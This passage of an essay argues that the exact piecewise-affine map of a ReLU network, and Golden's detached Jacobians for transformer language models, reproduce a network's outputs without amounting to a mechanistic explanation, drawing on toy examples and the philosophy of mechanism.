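# Why an exact local affine map of a ReLU network is not a mechanistic explanation

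## The affine map of one region of a ReLU network

A ReLU network is a neural network whose only nonlinear operation is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Every other step is affine, meaning that it multiplies numbers by constants, adds the products and adds one more constant. The graph of a ReLU has two straight pieces, so a network that chains many ReLUs with affine steps has a graph with many flat pieces, and its input space divides into finitely many regions. Inside each region, the network's output is exactly Ax + b, where x is the input and the matrix A and vector b are constant. Anyone who has the network's weights can write A and b in closed form.

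Few facts about a trained network are as definite as the affine map it computes on a region. Training adjusts thousands or billions of weights without anyone choosing a rule for the network to follow, and people generally cannot tell from the weights why it gave one answer rather than another. Several research groups have therefore offered the affine map as an exact explanation of the network's behaviour. One group presents the map as mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain neural networks by their internal workings.

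### Layers, units and gates

A feedforward network transforms its input in stages called layers. The input is a list of numbers x, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph or the entries on a loan application. The first layer multiplies x by a matrix of weights W1, adds a vector of constants b1 (the biases), and applies the ReLU to each entry of the result. The second layer does the same to the first layer's output, with weights W2 and biases b2. Layers between the input and output are called hidden layers, and each entry of a hidden layer is a unit, or neuron. A unit's preactivation is its value just before the ReLU is applied. In a network with two hidden layers, the last step applies W3 and b3 without a ReLU to produce the output, which may be a predicted quantity or a score for each class. The weights and biases change during training and stay fixed afterwards.

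If a hidden unit's preactivation is positive for a given input, the unit is on and outputs that value. Otherwise the unit is off and outputs zero. This on or off state is the unit's gate, and the list of all the gates in the network is the input's gate pattern. A region is the set of all inputs that share a gate pattern.

Papers use different names for the gate pattern and the region. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) calls them the "activation pattern" and the "activation region", while other papers refer to a network's "configuration". Some authors count a preactivation of exactly zero as on and others count it as off. The choice doesn't affect the output, since the unit contributes zero either way.

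A network with N hidden units has 2^N conceivable gate patterns, but many never occur because the units depend on the same inputs. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy network with two inputs, two units in the first hidden layer and four in the second. Its six hidden units allow 64 patterns, but only 22 occur. In the part of the input space where the first unit of the first layer is on and the other is off, all four units of the second layer receive the same positive number, multiplied by 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 respectively, and each is on if its product exceeds 0.3. The fourth unit can be on only if the other three are too, so no input there turns on only the third and fourth.

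### Deriving the map

Once we know which gates are on, we can derive the affine map by replacing each ReLU with multiplication by 1 if its gate is on and by 0 if it is off.

Take a network with two hidden layers and one particular input x. Run the network on x and note the gates. Let D1 be the diagonal matrix that has a 1 on its diagonal for each first-layer unit that is on, a 0 for each that is off, and zeros everywhere else. Let D2 be the same for the second layer. The output of the first layer is

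ReLU(W1 x + b1) = D1 (W1 x + b1).

The second layer applies its weights and biases to this vector and then its own gates, which gives

D2 (W2 D1 (W1 x + b1) + b2).

The last step applies W3 and b3:

f(x) = W3 D2 (W2 D1 (W1 x + b1) + b2) + b3.

No ReLU remains in this expression. Multiplying out the brackets and collecting the terms that contain x gives f(x) = Ax + b, with

A = W3 D2 W2 D1 W1

b = W3 D2 W2 D1 b1 + W3 D2 b2 + b3.

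D1 and D2 depend on x only through its gate pattern, so every input with the same pattern has the same A and b. The formula derived from one input therefore holds throughout that input's region, and it is the region's local affine map.

Each further hidden layer adds one weight matrix and one diagonal matrix to the product. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, extend the argument to any activation function made of straight pieces, with the slope of the active piece replacing the one or zero on the diagonal. If a classifier ends in a softmax, the affine map gives the scores, which the softmax then turns into probabilities.

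The size of A depends only on the number of inputs and outputs. For a network that sorts images of 28 by 28 pixels into ten classes, A has ten rows of 784 coefficients in every region, whether the network has twenty hidden units or twenty thousand. The coefficient that links one input to one output is a sum over all the paths between them that run only through units that are on, and each path contributes the product of the weights along it. The zeros in D1 and D2 remove every path through a unit that is off.

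An example from Stargalla and colleagues' paper shows the formula at work. Their network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each and no biases, and it computes max(−x2, min(0, −x1)). The rows of W1 are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The rows of W2 are (−1, 1, −1), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and W3 is the single row (1, −1, 1). At the input (1, 2) the first-layer preactivations are 1, 2 and −2, so the first two units are on and the third is off. The second-layer preactivations are 1, 2 and 0, which again leaves the first two on and the third off. Both D1 and D2 therefore have the diagonal (1, 1, 0). The product W2 D1 W1 has the rows (−1, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0), the matrix D2 leaves it as it is, and multiplication by W3 gives

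A = (−1, 1) − (0, 1) = (−1, 0).

With b = 0, the local affine map is f(x) = −x1. At (1, 2) it gives −1, and so does the network.

Nobody has to multiply these matrices by hand, because standard machine-learning software can compute A as the network's Jacobian at x, which is the matrix of the output's derivatives with respect to each input. Then b = f(x) − Ax. As Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2020) point out in *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks*, the Jacobian and the output at a point together determine the affine function completely.

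### Why the region is a convex polytope

The map would be of little use without a description of where it holds. That description comes out of the same derivation.

The preactivation of each unit in the first hidden layer is an affine function of x, given by a row of W1 times x plus a bias. A flat boundary (a line if there are two inputs, a plane if there are three, a hyperplane in general) separates the inputs where the preactivation is positive from those where it is not. Each side of the boundary is called a half-space. Fixing all the first-layer gates selects one half-space per unit and keeps only the inputs that lie in all of them.

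For the inputs that remain, D1 is constant, so the second-layer preactivations are W2 D1 W1 x + W2 D1 b1 + b2. This is again affine in x, so each second-layer gate adds one more half-space. The same argument applies to any further layers. The region is therefore the set of inputs that satisfy one linear inequality for each hidden unit. Half-spaces are convex, and an intersection of convex sets is convex. If two inputs have the same gate pattern, every input on the line segment between them therefore has it too.

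A set bounded by finitely many flat faces in this way is a convex polytope. Mathematicians reserve "polytope" for bounded sets and call the general case a polyhedron, but interpretability papers use "polytope" for both. The difference disappears when the inputs are bounded, as pixel values are. Many of the inequalities are usually redundant. In the network just described, the region around (1, 2) is defined by six inequalities, one per hidden unit, but they reduce to x1 > 0 and x2 > x1.

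A second-layer boundary is flat only within a set of inputs that share the same first-layer gates. Where it meets the boundary of a first-layer unit, D1 changes, and the second-layer boundary can change direction. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, call the boundaries of units in deeper layers "bent hyperplanes" for this reason. The bends occur only on the borders between regions.

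The boundaries between regions have zero volume, so an input drawn at random from a continuous distribution almost surely lies in the interior of a region. All inputs in a small enough ball around it have the same gates and the same affine map. A network can also have gate patterns that occur only on boundaries. In Stargalla and colleagues' network, two of the seven patterns occur only along half-lines.

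When regions are defined by gates, two neighbouring regions can have different gate patterns and the same affine map. Some authors merge such regions and speak only of the pieces of the function, and the literature has often blurred the distinction. Stargalla and colleagues count six definitions of "linear region" in use that do not agree with each other. Regions defined by gates are always convex, but merged pieces need not be, as Hanin and Rolnick stress. For example, besides its two half-lines, the same small network has five regions but only three different maps, 0, −x1 and −x2, and −x2 holds in three of the regions. The inputs (−10, −1) and (3, 2) both fall under −x2, while their midpoint, (−3.5, 0.5), falls under 0.

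### Network A

An even smaller network is enough to raise most of the questions about what the map explains. Call it network A. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, both positive, and one hidden layer with two units:

h1 = ReLU(x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

Its output is h1 + h2, and all its biases are zero.

Network A computes the larger of its two inputs. If x1 is larger, h2 equals x1 − x2, and adding this to x2 gives x1. If x2 is larger, x1 − x2 is negative, so h2 is zero and the output is x2. The construction uses the identity max(s, t) = t + ReLU(s − t). *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum* (2026) recounts the use of this identity in the literature on the depth of ReLU networks, where the maximum is the standard test case.

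Restricting the inputs to positive values keeps the network small. At (−1, −2), where the maximum is −1, network A would give 1, because ReLU(x2) is zero instead of x2. *Towards Lower Bounds on the Depth of ReLU Neural Networks* (Hertrich, Basu and colleagues, 2021) shows the full version, which corrects the error by subtracting the output of a third hidden unit, ReLU(−x2). That unit is always zero for positive inputs, so network A is the same network without it.

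At the input (5, 3), h1 is 3 and h2 is 2. The output is 5. Both units are on, so D1 is the identity matrix. With only one hidden layer the formula shortens to A = W2 D1 W1, where W1 has the rows (0, 1) and (1, −1), and W2 is the row (1, 1). The result is

A = (0, 1) + (1, −1) = (1, 0),

with zero bias. In words, the network's output equals x1. This holds at (5, 3) and at every other input in the region, which consists of all positive inputs with x1 greater than x2.

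Now raise x2 from 3 to 6 and leave x1 at 5. As long as x2 stays below 5, the map is still (1, 0) and the output stays at 5. When x2 reaches 5, the preactivation of h2 falls to zero, and from there on the unit is off. The second row of W1 drops out of the sum, which leaves A = (0, 1). At (5, 6) the output is 6. For positive inputs the unit h1 is always on, so these two maps are the only ones:

| Inputs (both positive) | h1 | h2 | A | b |
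|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 greater than x2 | on | on | (1, 0) | 0 |
| x2 greater than or equal to x1 | on | off | (0, 1) | 0 |

On the line x1 = x2 the two maps give the same value, so the output does not jump between regions. This is true of every ReLU network, because the preactivation of the unit that switches is exactly zero at the boundary, and multiplying it by one or by zero gives the same result. The slope does change. The slopes of network A's two maps differ by (1, −1), which is the weight vector of h2 multiplied by the weight 1 that connects h2 to the output. In a larger network, a crossing that switches a single unit changes the matrix A only by that unit's contribution. The maps of all regions come from the same weight matrices, with different diagonal matrices of ones and zeros in between, so they are not separate models.

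### The map as a proposed explanation

In *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, an early paper that made the case for ReLUs in deep networks, Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011) noted that the input selects which units are active and that, once they are selected, the output is a linear function of the input. They wrote that the only nonlinearity comes from this "path selection", and described a rectifier network as an exponential number of linear models that share parameters. They were interested in how this helps training, since the error signal that adjusts the weights passes well along the active paths.

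Theorists then began to count the regions. *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013) shows that, asymptotically, deep networks can have many more regions than shallow networks with the same number of hidden units. The number of regions became a standard measure of how complicated a function an architecture can express. This measure is appealing because ReLU networks can compute every continuous function made of finitely many affine pieces. Arora and colleagues showed this in 2018, and Hertrich and colleagues take it as their starting point. In this line of work, the coefficients of a region's affine map hardly matter.

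Chu and colleagues used the coefficients of the local affine map to explain a network's predictions. They objected that existing explanation methods were not guaranteed to describe the network itself. LIME, for example, slightly alters an input many times, records the network's outputs and fits a simple linear model to them. The fitted model may disagree with the network even at the input it is meant to explain. Chu and colleagues' method, OpenBox, computes the local affine map instead. It treats the row of A for each class as that class's "decision features", as a statistician reads the coefficients of a logistic regression. Every input in a region receives the same explanation, which reproduces the network's predictions exactly. They confirmed this on small networks that classify items of clothing.

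Sudjianto and colleagues, from the bank Wells Fargo and two universities, adopted the idea for settings where a regulator may ask for reasons. They call the affine maps "local linear models" and describe a trained network as a set of them, each of which applies in its own region. On this basis they claim "intrinsic interpretability" for ReLU networks, in contrast to explanations produced by a separate method after training. They apply their tools to credit risk in home lending.

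The most recent description of the map is also the strongest. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping*, Barua, Ahmed and Begum (2026) derive the same A and b for an input and present them as the precise linear rule that the network uses for it. They say that existing methods often fail to give clear insight into the computations within each layer, and they offer their own method, built around the map, as a remedy.

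Given the same network and input, all three groups correctly compute the same matrix and vector. Suppose someone receives the map (1, 0) with zero bias for network A, and the two inequalities that define the region. They can then calculate the network's output for every input in that region without running the network. They could do the same for an image classifier, using 784 coefficients per class and a longer list of inequalities. The important disagreement between the groups is over how much this person knows about how the network works.

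## What it means for the map to be exact

The case for the local affine map as an explanation rests on an argument that its advocates rarely set out in full. It has three premises:

1. The map reproduces the network's output without error.
2. A linear function is easy to interpret.
3. Anything that reproduces the output without error and is easy to interpret explains how the network computes the output.

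If all three hold, the map explains how the network computes.

The derivation of A and b proves premise 1. The map's advocates see this exactness as its great advantage over rival methods. Golden, Sandler and York (2025), in *Equivalent linear mappings of deep networks are a promising path for biology*, remark that methods such as LIME always come with the warning "approximate". Chu and colleagues make exactness part of the task by requiring the interpreting model to be mathematically equivalent to the network, so that it describes the network's behaviour truthfully.

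Premise 2 also has support. *A Tour of Convolutional Networks Guided by Linear Interpreters* (2019) calls linear systems "generally considered interpretable", since each row of the matrix shows which input pixels contribute to an output pixel. Chu and colleagues use a weaker standard, calling a model interpretable if it gives its decision features in closed form, which a matrix of any size does. Others who work with such maps are less confident. Golden and colleagues concede that it is "open to debate" whether the linear model is an ideal of interpretability. *Switched linear projections for neural network interpretability* (2019) writes a single neuron's activity as a linear function of the input and splits it into one contribution per pixel. The paper reports that, for the image classifier VGG16, pictures of these contributions gave no good idea of what was happening inside the network.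 Coefficients on single inputs can therefore be hard to interpret, but the argument would have a problem even if they were easy to interpret.

The problem is premise 3. Zero error means only that the outputs match, but the conclusion is about the steps that produce them. The more descriptions there are that match the outputs equally well, the less we can infer about those steps, and a narrower range of inputs allows more such descriptions.

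### A point, a region, everywhere

A description is exact at a point if it gives the network's output for one particular input. It is exact in a region if it does so for every input in the region, and exact everywhere if it does so for every input the network can receive. Network A, which returns the larger of two positive inputs, shows the difference. All the descriptions in this table are exact at (5, 3):

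| Description | Output at (5, 3) | Output at (7, 3) | Output at (5, 6) | Where it is exact by design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The constant 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | at the point (5, 3) |
| (25/34)x1 + (15/34)x2 | 5 | 6.47 | 6.32 | at the point (5, 3) |
| x1 | 5 | 7 | 5 | in the region where x1 is greater than x2 |
| Both affine maps, each with its region | 5 | 7 | 6 | everywhere |
| Network A itself | 5 | 7 | 6 | |

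The phrase "exact explanation" can leave unclear whether the explanation is exact everywhere or only in one region. Chu and colleagues define exactness for the whole set of linear classifiers, which matches the network everywhere. The explanation a user receives for one prediction is a single classifier from that set, and it is exact only in its own region. Sudjianto and colleagues treat the two claims separately, with a theorem about the map on one region and a lemma that the regions together fill the input space.

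The local affine map is the only affine function that matches the network exactly throughout its region. If two affine functions both matched the network there, their difference would be an affine function that equals zero on a ball of inputs. The only such function is zero everywhere, so the two functions would be the same.

### Exactness at a point is cheap

At a single point the situation is very different. Take any nonzero input x, and let y be the network's output for it. Write x as a row, xᵀ, and let ‖x‖² be the sum of the squares of its entries. Now define the matrix

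M = y xᵀ / ‖x‖².

Since xᵀx is the same number as ‖x‖²,

Mx = y (xᵀx) / ‖x‖² = y.

M is linear and reproduces the output exactly. Every row of M is a multiple of xᵀ, so M has rank one. It is computed from only the input x and the output y, so someone who had never seen the network's weights could write it down. M would be the same if the same y had come from a different network or a random-number generator.

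The second row of the table is this matrix for network A at (5, 3), where the output is 5 and ‖x‖² is 25 + 9 = 34. If we read the matrix as an explanation, x2 contributes about 1.32 of the output. But small changes to x2 don't affect network A's output at this point.

M is also one of infinitely many matrices that give the exact output at a single input. For the image classifier with 784 pixels and ten classes, a matrix has 7,840 coefficients, and matching the output at one image imposes only ten equations on them. With a constant term, an even simpler solution is to set A to zero and b to y.

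The rank-one matrix therefore satisfies the first two premises at a point but explains nothing about how the network computes its output. Premise 3 can hold only if it requires more than exactness at a point.

Matching the network on more inputs does not do much more to explain it. A lookup table of finitely many inputs and their outputs is exact on all of them, and each line is easy to read. For digital images, the table could in principle be complete, since 784 pixels with 256 brightness levels each allow a huge but finite number of images. That table would be exact on every image but would still leave out every step between input and output.

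### Golden's exact matrices for language models

The difference between a point and a region matters in practice because the most ambitious use of exact linear maps so far works at single points. In *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, Golden (2025) extends the idea to Llama, Qwen and Gemma, three families of transformer language models whose weights anyone can download. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector called its embedding. Its layers process these vectors and produce an output embedding, from which a final matrix computes a score for every possible next token.

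Golden starts from ReLU networks without biases, where b is zero and the Jacobian times the input gives the output. This fails for a transformer because it multiplies together quantities that both depend on the input. For example, the product x1x2 equals 6 at (2, 3). Its derivatives there are 3 and 2, and multiplying them by the inputs gives 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12, twice the right answer. If we freeze x1, treating it as the constant 2, the function becomes 2x2. Its derivatives are then 0 and 2, and the same calculation gives 0 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 6.

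Golden freezes one factor of this kind in each of three operations. The activation function Swish multiplies its input x by sigmoid(βx), a number between 0 and 1 that acts as a gate. Golden freezes the sigmoid and leaves x as a variable. Normalisation divides a vector by a measure of its size, and Golden freezes the divisor. Attention, which moves information between tokens, adds up vectors called values with weights that a softmax computes from the text. The values are linear in the operation's input, so Golden freezes only the softmax weights.

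In software, this means treating the frozen factors as constants when computing derivatives. The model's output does not change. The derivatives form what Golden calls the detached Jacobian, a set of matrices with one for each input token. Multiplying each token's embedding by its matrix and adding the products gives the output embedding. In Llama 3.2 3B, a small model with about three billion weights, each matrix is 3,072 by 3,072. Computing the full set for eight tokens takes about ten seconds on one graphics processor.

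The first version of *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) reports a relative error between the local map's output and the model's output of about 10⁻⁶ in single precision and about 10⁻³ in half precision. The later version used double precision and reduced the error to below 10⁻¹³. The error shrinks as precision increases, as rounding error does, so there is no reason to doubt that the equation itself is exact. The result from the ordinary Jacobian is far from the model's output.

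But the equation holds only at the input for which Golden computed the matrices. He writes that the detached Jacobian will be "extremely different" a short distance away. A ReLU gate stays at one or zero throughout a region, whereas a sigmoid, a divisor or an attention weight generally changes with any change to the input. The first version of the paper called the models locally linear; the revised version accordingly calls them "pointwise" linear.

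Golden doubts that this limitation matters much for language models, because text can only produce the embeddings of actual tokens and no prompt lands in the space between them. But this also means that each set of matrices accounts for only one prompt. A collection of them has the form of a lookup table with matrices in place of outputs. Golden and colleagues acknowledge that the researcher has to interpret a large collection of linear models instead of one nonlinear network. They say this turns a very hard mathematical problem into a hard data problem.

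### What the matrices reveal

Golden analyzes the matrices with a singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces ordered by strength. Each piece pairs an input direction (its right singular vector) with an output direction (its left singular vector). Golden then looks for the tokens closest to each direction.

For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The left singular vectors decode to candidates for the next word, including "most" and "first". The right singular vectors decode to variants of words in the prompt, such as "bridge" and "Marin", along with tokens with no clear connection to it. Golden also decodes the matrices for each layer's output. In Qwen 3 14B, which completes the same prompt with "only", the early layers decode to nothing intelligible. From about layer 25, the decoded tokens include many words for bridges,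 highways and exits, and in the last layers "span", "deck" and "coastline" also appear.

A few singular directions account for most of each matrix. Stable rank is one measure of this. It equals 1 for a rank-one matrix and grows as more directions contribute. Across 100 short phrases, the matrix for the first token had an average stable rank of 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. Golden takes the low rank to mean that a few singular vectors can approximate the whole forward computation.

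Much of this would also be true of the arbitrary matrix. For a prompt with several tokens, we can give each token the matrix y xᵀ divided by the sum of the squared lengths of all the embeddings, where x is that token's embedding. Together these matrices reproduce the output exactly. Each has a stable rank of 1. Its left singular vector is the output embedding scaled to length one, so it decodes to the model's top predictions, with "most" in first place. Its right singular vector points along the token's embedding and decodes to that token. By these measures the arbitrary matrices look even cleaner than Golden's, so low rank and sensible decodings cannot show that a matrix has captured the computation.

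The same applies to part of Golden's evidence from steering, which means changing a model's output by altering its internal activity. He computed the detached Jacobian of a middle layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate", applied it to the embeddings of a new prompt and mixed the result into that layer's activity. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. Llama 3.1 8B, given a prompt about a trip to Arizona, put a "Bright Golden Gate Bridge" trail in the Grand Canyon. Golden presents these as pilot results and takes them to validate that the matrices capture real semantic representations. But the rank-one matrices for the same phrase would turn any new prompt into some multiple of the layer's activity for "The Golden Gate". Adding a fixed vector like this is the standard steering technique, and with a suitable scale it could well produce the same effect.

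A rank-one matrix has only one pair of singular vectors, so only the detached Jacobian's weaker singular vectors go beyond what such a matrix could provide. For the phrase "The broken", Qwen's second left singular vector decoded to Chinese words for a bicycle, a vase, a necklace and a window, all of which can break. Golden found this kind of multilingual pattern in 38 of the 100 phrases. If we can learn something about these models from the detached Jacobian that we can't learn from their inputs and outputs, the weaker singular vectors are the place to look. Comparing the detached Jacobian with arbitrary matrices that are equally exact would be a better test than comparing it with the ordinary Jacobian, which does not reproduce the output.

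### Built from the model's own weights

An advocate can reply that the comparison is unfair because the rank-one matrix is constructed without using the model's weights, while the detached Jacobian is a product of the model's weight matrices, with the frozen factors in between. A different model with the same output would generally have a different detached Jacobian.

The detached Jacobian, unlike the rank-one matrix, describes how the model's output would respond to a change in the embeddings if every frozen factor kept its value. In a ReLU network, the output actually responds this way to changes within a region, because the gates keep their values there. In a transformer, changing the prompt also changes the frozen factors, so the actual response can differ.

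The weights also don't fully determine which matrix the researcher gets. Llama's activation function, SwiGLU, multiplies Swish(Wx) by Zx, where W and Z are weight matrices. In the first version of the paper, Golden froze the Swish factor and kept Zx as a variable. One could instead freeze Zx and the sigmoid inside Swish, and keep Wx as a variable. Both choices reproduce the output exactly and use only the model's weights, but they give different matrices, because the first traces the output back through Z and the second through W. Exactness is not a reason to prefer either choice, just as it is not a reason to freeze x1 rather than x2 in the product x1x2.

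In each linear region of a ReLU network, only one affine map matches the network exactly, and finding it doesn't require the weights. Someone who can only send inputs to the network and read its outputs can recover the map for a 784-pixel image with 785 queries, one for the original image and one for each copy with a single pixel slightly changed. The changes must be small enough to stay in the region. Any two networks that compute the same function near an input have the same map there, however different their hidden layers are.

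Golden and colleagues' work in biology shows what such a map can do. They trained bias-free ReLU networks on simulated data that linked genes to a trait, so they knew each gene's true effect. Averaging the Jacobian over test inputs recovered these effects accurately, and averaging over combinations of two genes recovered the cases where one gene's effect depends on the other. These are discoveries about what a network has learned, which may be all a biologist wants. But any network that had learned the same function would give the same averages, so they can't show how this one computes it.

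A method that uses the weights can still fail to find a mechanism. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) makes this point about methods that split a network's weights into components, each meant to correspond to one mechanism. Even if the components add up exactly to the network's weights, and a single component is always enough to match the network's performance, the components could be completely unrelated to the network's mechanisms.

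*A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (2023) writes a ReLU layer as a linear map with a vector of modifiers that depends on the input. To get the modifiers, one first has to run the network on the input and observe them. According to the note, understanding how the network computes the modifiers from features of the input would be a start on understanding why it produces some output features and not others. An exact map takes the modifiers as given. Because it is built from the network's weights, it is a fact about the network, unlike an arbitrary matrix, but it matches the network's outputs without explaining how the network computes them.

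### Whether understanding needs exactness

Exactness might be necessary for an explanation even if it is not sufficient. According to Sullivan (2024) in *SIDEs*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop using black-box models for high-stakes decisions, because explanations of them "must be wrong". Taken literally, that claim does not fit the local affine map, which has no error in its region. The map's advocates can fairly say that it meets the demand for fidelity, which LIME does not.

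Sullivan questions the demand for strict fidelity to the truth. Science has not historically insisted on it, and scientists routinely distort things on purpose, which philosophers call idealisation. For example, the ideal gas law treats molecules as points that do not attract each other. Real molecules take up space and do attract each other, but because the law leaves so much out, it helps people understand why a sealed can bursts in a fire.

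Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, applies this thought to explanations of AI systems. He responds to the objection that methods like LIME only offer rationalisations because they build a second system that works quite differently from the original. He argues that we should treat the second system as an idealised scientific model, which can give adequate understanding without perfect fidelity, and even without computing by a similar algorithm. Philosophers have not settled the matter, and Knoks and Raleigh (2025) return to it in *Skepticism about Post-hoc Explainability and Idealized Models*.

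Network A gives some support to Fleisher's side. The sentence "it returns the larger of its two inputs" is false if we allow negative inputs, since the network returns 1 at (−1, −2). The map (1, 0) is exact in its region, but a newcomer would learn far more about network A from the false sentence, including what happens when x2 exceeds x1.

Exactness is still useful. Sudjianto and colleagues point to an attack that can hide a model's bias from LIME and from SHAP, another popular method in the same family. An approximate explanation can omit what an auditor is looking for, and the auditor may be unable to tell. The local affine map rules this out within its region. If a lending model's coefficient for an applicant's age is zero there, changing the age alone cannot change the score unless it moves the applicant into another region. A regulator may value that guarantee more than a better account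 of how the model works.

The map's advocates can also use Fleisher's defence. If understanding a system does not require an account of its algorithm, a local affine map can help someone understand a network's behaviour while leaving out everything in its hidden layers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, lists as an open question which exact equivalent or approximation of a network is best for interpreting it. But premise 3 commits the map's advocates to an account of how the network computes, which they cannot give without describing its algorithm.

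## What makes an explanation mechanistic

Calling an explanation mechanistic is a claim about its content. Philosophers of science have described in some detail how a description of a mechanism differs from a formula that gives the right results, and neural network researchers have adapted their ideas. Barua and colleagues claim that the local affine map is a mechanistic explanation, so their method is a good case to test against these definitions.

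### Parts, activities and organisation

The philosophers Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver (2000) gave a much-quoted definition of mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a start to a finish (quoted in Levy, 2014, *What was Hodgkin and Huxley’s Achievement?*). To explain how the heart pumps blood, for example, we describe its chambers, valves and muscle, say what each does, and show how their arrangement moves the blood. Other authors speak of parts and operations instead of entities and activities, but the idea is the same.

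A model can reproduce what a system does without describing the mechanism that does it. In *When mechanistic models explain*, Craver (2006) calls such models phenomenal. Ptolemy's astronomy predicts where the planets will appear, yet nobody now thinks that its epicycles explain why planets move. A slide rule can multiply numbers, but a diagram of one doesn't explain how most people multiply. According to Craver, a model's accuracy and its explanatory force can vary independently.

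Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, turned this idea into a test. They argue that a mathematical model in neuroscience explains a phenomenon only if its variables plausibly correspond to parts of the mechanism behind the phenomenon, or to properties of those parts, and the dependencies between the variables plausibly correspond to causal relations between the parts. A model that fails this test only redescribes the phenomenon.

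Craver allows a mechanistic explanation to leave out details, because a complete description of a mechanism would be too long to use. How much to leave out depends on what the model is for. He warns against filler terms, which are words such as "encode", "process" and "represent" when they stand for an activity that nobody can specify. These terms are harmless as placeholders for future work, but they create an illusion of understanding if people forget that they are placeholders.

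### The dispute over Hodgkin and Huxley's equations

Craver's main example is a set of equations that the physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952. The equations describe the action potential, the brief electrical pulse nerve cells use to communicate. During a pulse, the cell's membrane first lets sodium ions in, which raises the voltage across the membrane, and then lets potassium ions out, which lowers it again. How readily the membrane conducts each kind of ion depends on the voltage, and the resulting currents change the voltage.

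For the potassium current the equation is

I = g n⁴ (V − E).

Here V is the voltage across the membrane, E is the voltage at which potassium has no net tendency to flow, and g is the membrane's maximum conductance for potassium. The variable n lies between 0 and 1 and changes with voltage and time. The sodium equation has the same form, with m³h in place of n⁴. The variables n, m and h are usually called gating variables. Hodgkin and Huxley chose the curves for these variables because the curves matched the measurements and were easy to calculate with. The equations with these curves predicted the size and shape of the pulse very accurately.

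Hodgkin and Huxley suggested a physical interpretation of their equations, in which n⁴ is the probability that four particles in the membrane are all in the right place. They added that the equations' success was no evidence for this interpretation, that the equations were an "empirical description", and that very different equations would probably have predicted the cell's behaviour equally well. Craver accepts this description. He argues that the equations don't explain the changes in conductance, because they describe how it changes without showing what causes the changes. He quotes the neuroscientist Michael Mauk, who remarks that lookup tables could have done the same job. In Craver's view, the explanation came only when later researchers discovered the workings of ion channels, the proteins in the membrane that open and close.

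Levy replies that this misdescribes Hodgkin and Huxley's achievement. He points out that in their next sentence they call simple changes in permeability "a sufficient explanation" of a wide range of phenomena. He also separates two ways in which a model can lack detail. A sketch has a gap because its authors don't know what belongs there, and filling the gap improves the explanation. An abstraction omits detail on purpose because the detail makes no difference to the question. According to Levy, the equations treat the membrane as many independent gates, each open or closed, and show how their states add up to the behaviour of the whole cell. Hodgkin and Huxley had some evidence for this picture. They had looked for, but not found, the electrical signature of a rival process in which a carrier molecule moves ions across the membrane. Recordings from single channels later confirmed the picture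 without any knowledge of the channels' structure. Pence (2017), in *Potential Controversies*, also argues that Craver's side has misread Hodgkin and Huxley, and that their model is causal.

Levy's reading fits both of Hodgkin and Huxley's remarks, but it gives little support for calling the affine map mechanistic, because Levy defends the equations by showing that they represent parts of the nerve cell. The sodium and potassium currents are separate terms, and the gating variables stand for the share of gates that are open. Levy and Craver disagree about how much an explanation must include about the parts, but neither suggests that a model could be mechanistic without representing any.

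The equations also have a close counterpart to the affine map. If we freeze n, m and h at their values at one instant, the conductances are constants and the current through the membrane is an affine function of the voltage. This function closely approximates the current just after a sudden jump in voltage, before the gates respond. But a membrane with frozen gates would never produce an action potential, which depends on the gates opening and closing as the voltage changes. The local affine map likewise holds a network's gates fixed. Craver faulted Hodgkin and Huxley for describing how the gates move without saying what moves them, and the affine map doesn't even describe how a network's gates change.

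### Definitions for neural networks

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) distinguishes a broad and a narrow technical sense of "mechanistic" in research on neural networks, along with two looser uses that refer to a research community. In the broad sense, any work that describes a model's internals, such as its weights or its activations (the values its units take on an input), is mechanistic. In the narrow sense, an explanation must give a causal account of how the network gets from input to output, in terms of its intermediate representations. This excludes tests that only compare inputs with outputs, and findings that some internal activity only correlates with a property of the input.

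One of Saphra and Wiegreffe's examples of the narrow sense is an account of how a language model continues the sequence ABABA with B. Some of the model's attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, locate an earlier A, and others attend to the token after it. Some researchers count an explanation as mechanistic only if it covers the complete causal path from input to output. By that standard the account is incomplete, because it leaves out how the model recognises a repeating pattern. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that most early work in the field would fail this stricter test and that few researchers have adopted it.

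Chris Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish the analysis of circuits from saliency methods, which mark the pixels that matter most to an image classifier's decision and which were then meeting growing scepticism. The simplest saliency method takes the derivative of a class's score with respect to each pixel. In a ReLU network, those derivatives are one row of A, the matrix in the local affine map. Calling that row by itself a mechanistic explanation therefore applies the term to the kind of result Olah meant it to exclude.

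Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, offer a more formal definition. They require an explanation to be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable:

- A model-level explanation concerns the neural network itself, as opposed to the larger software system around it.
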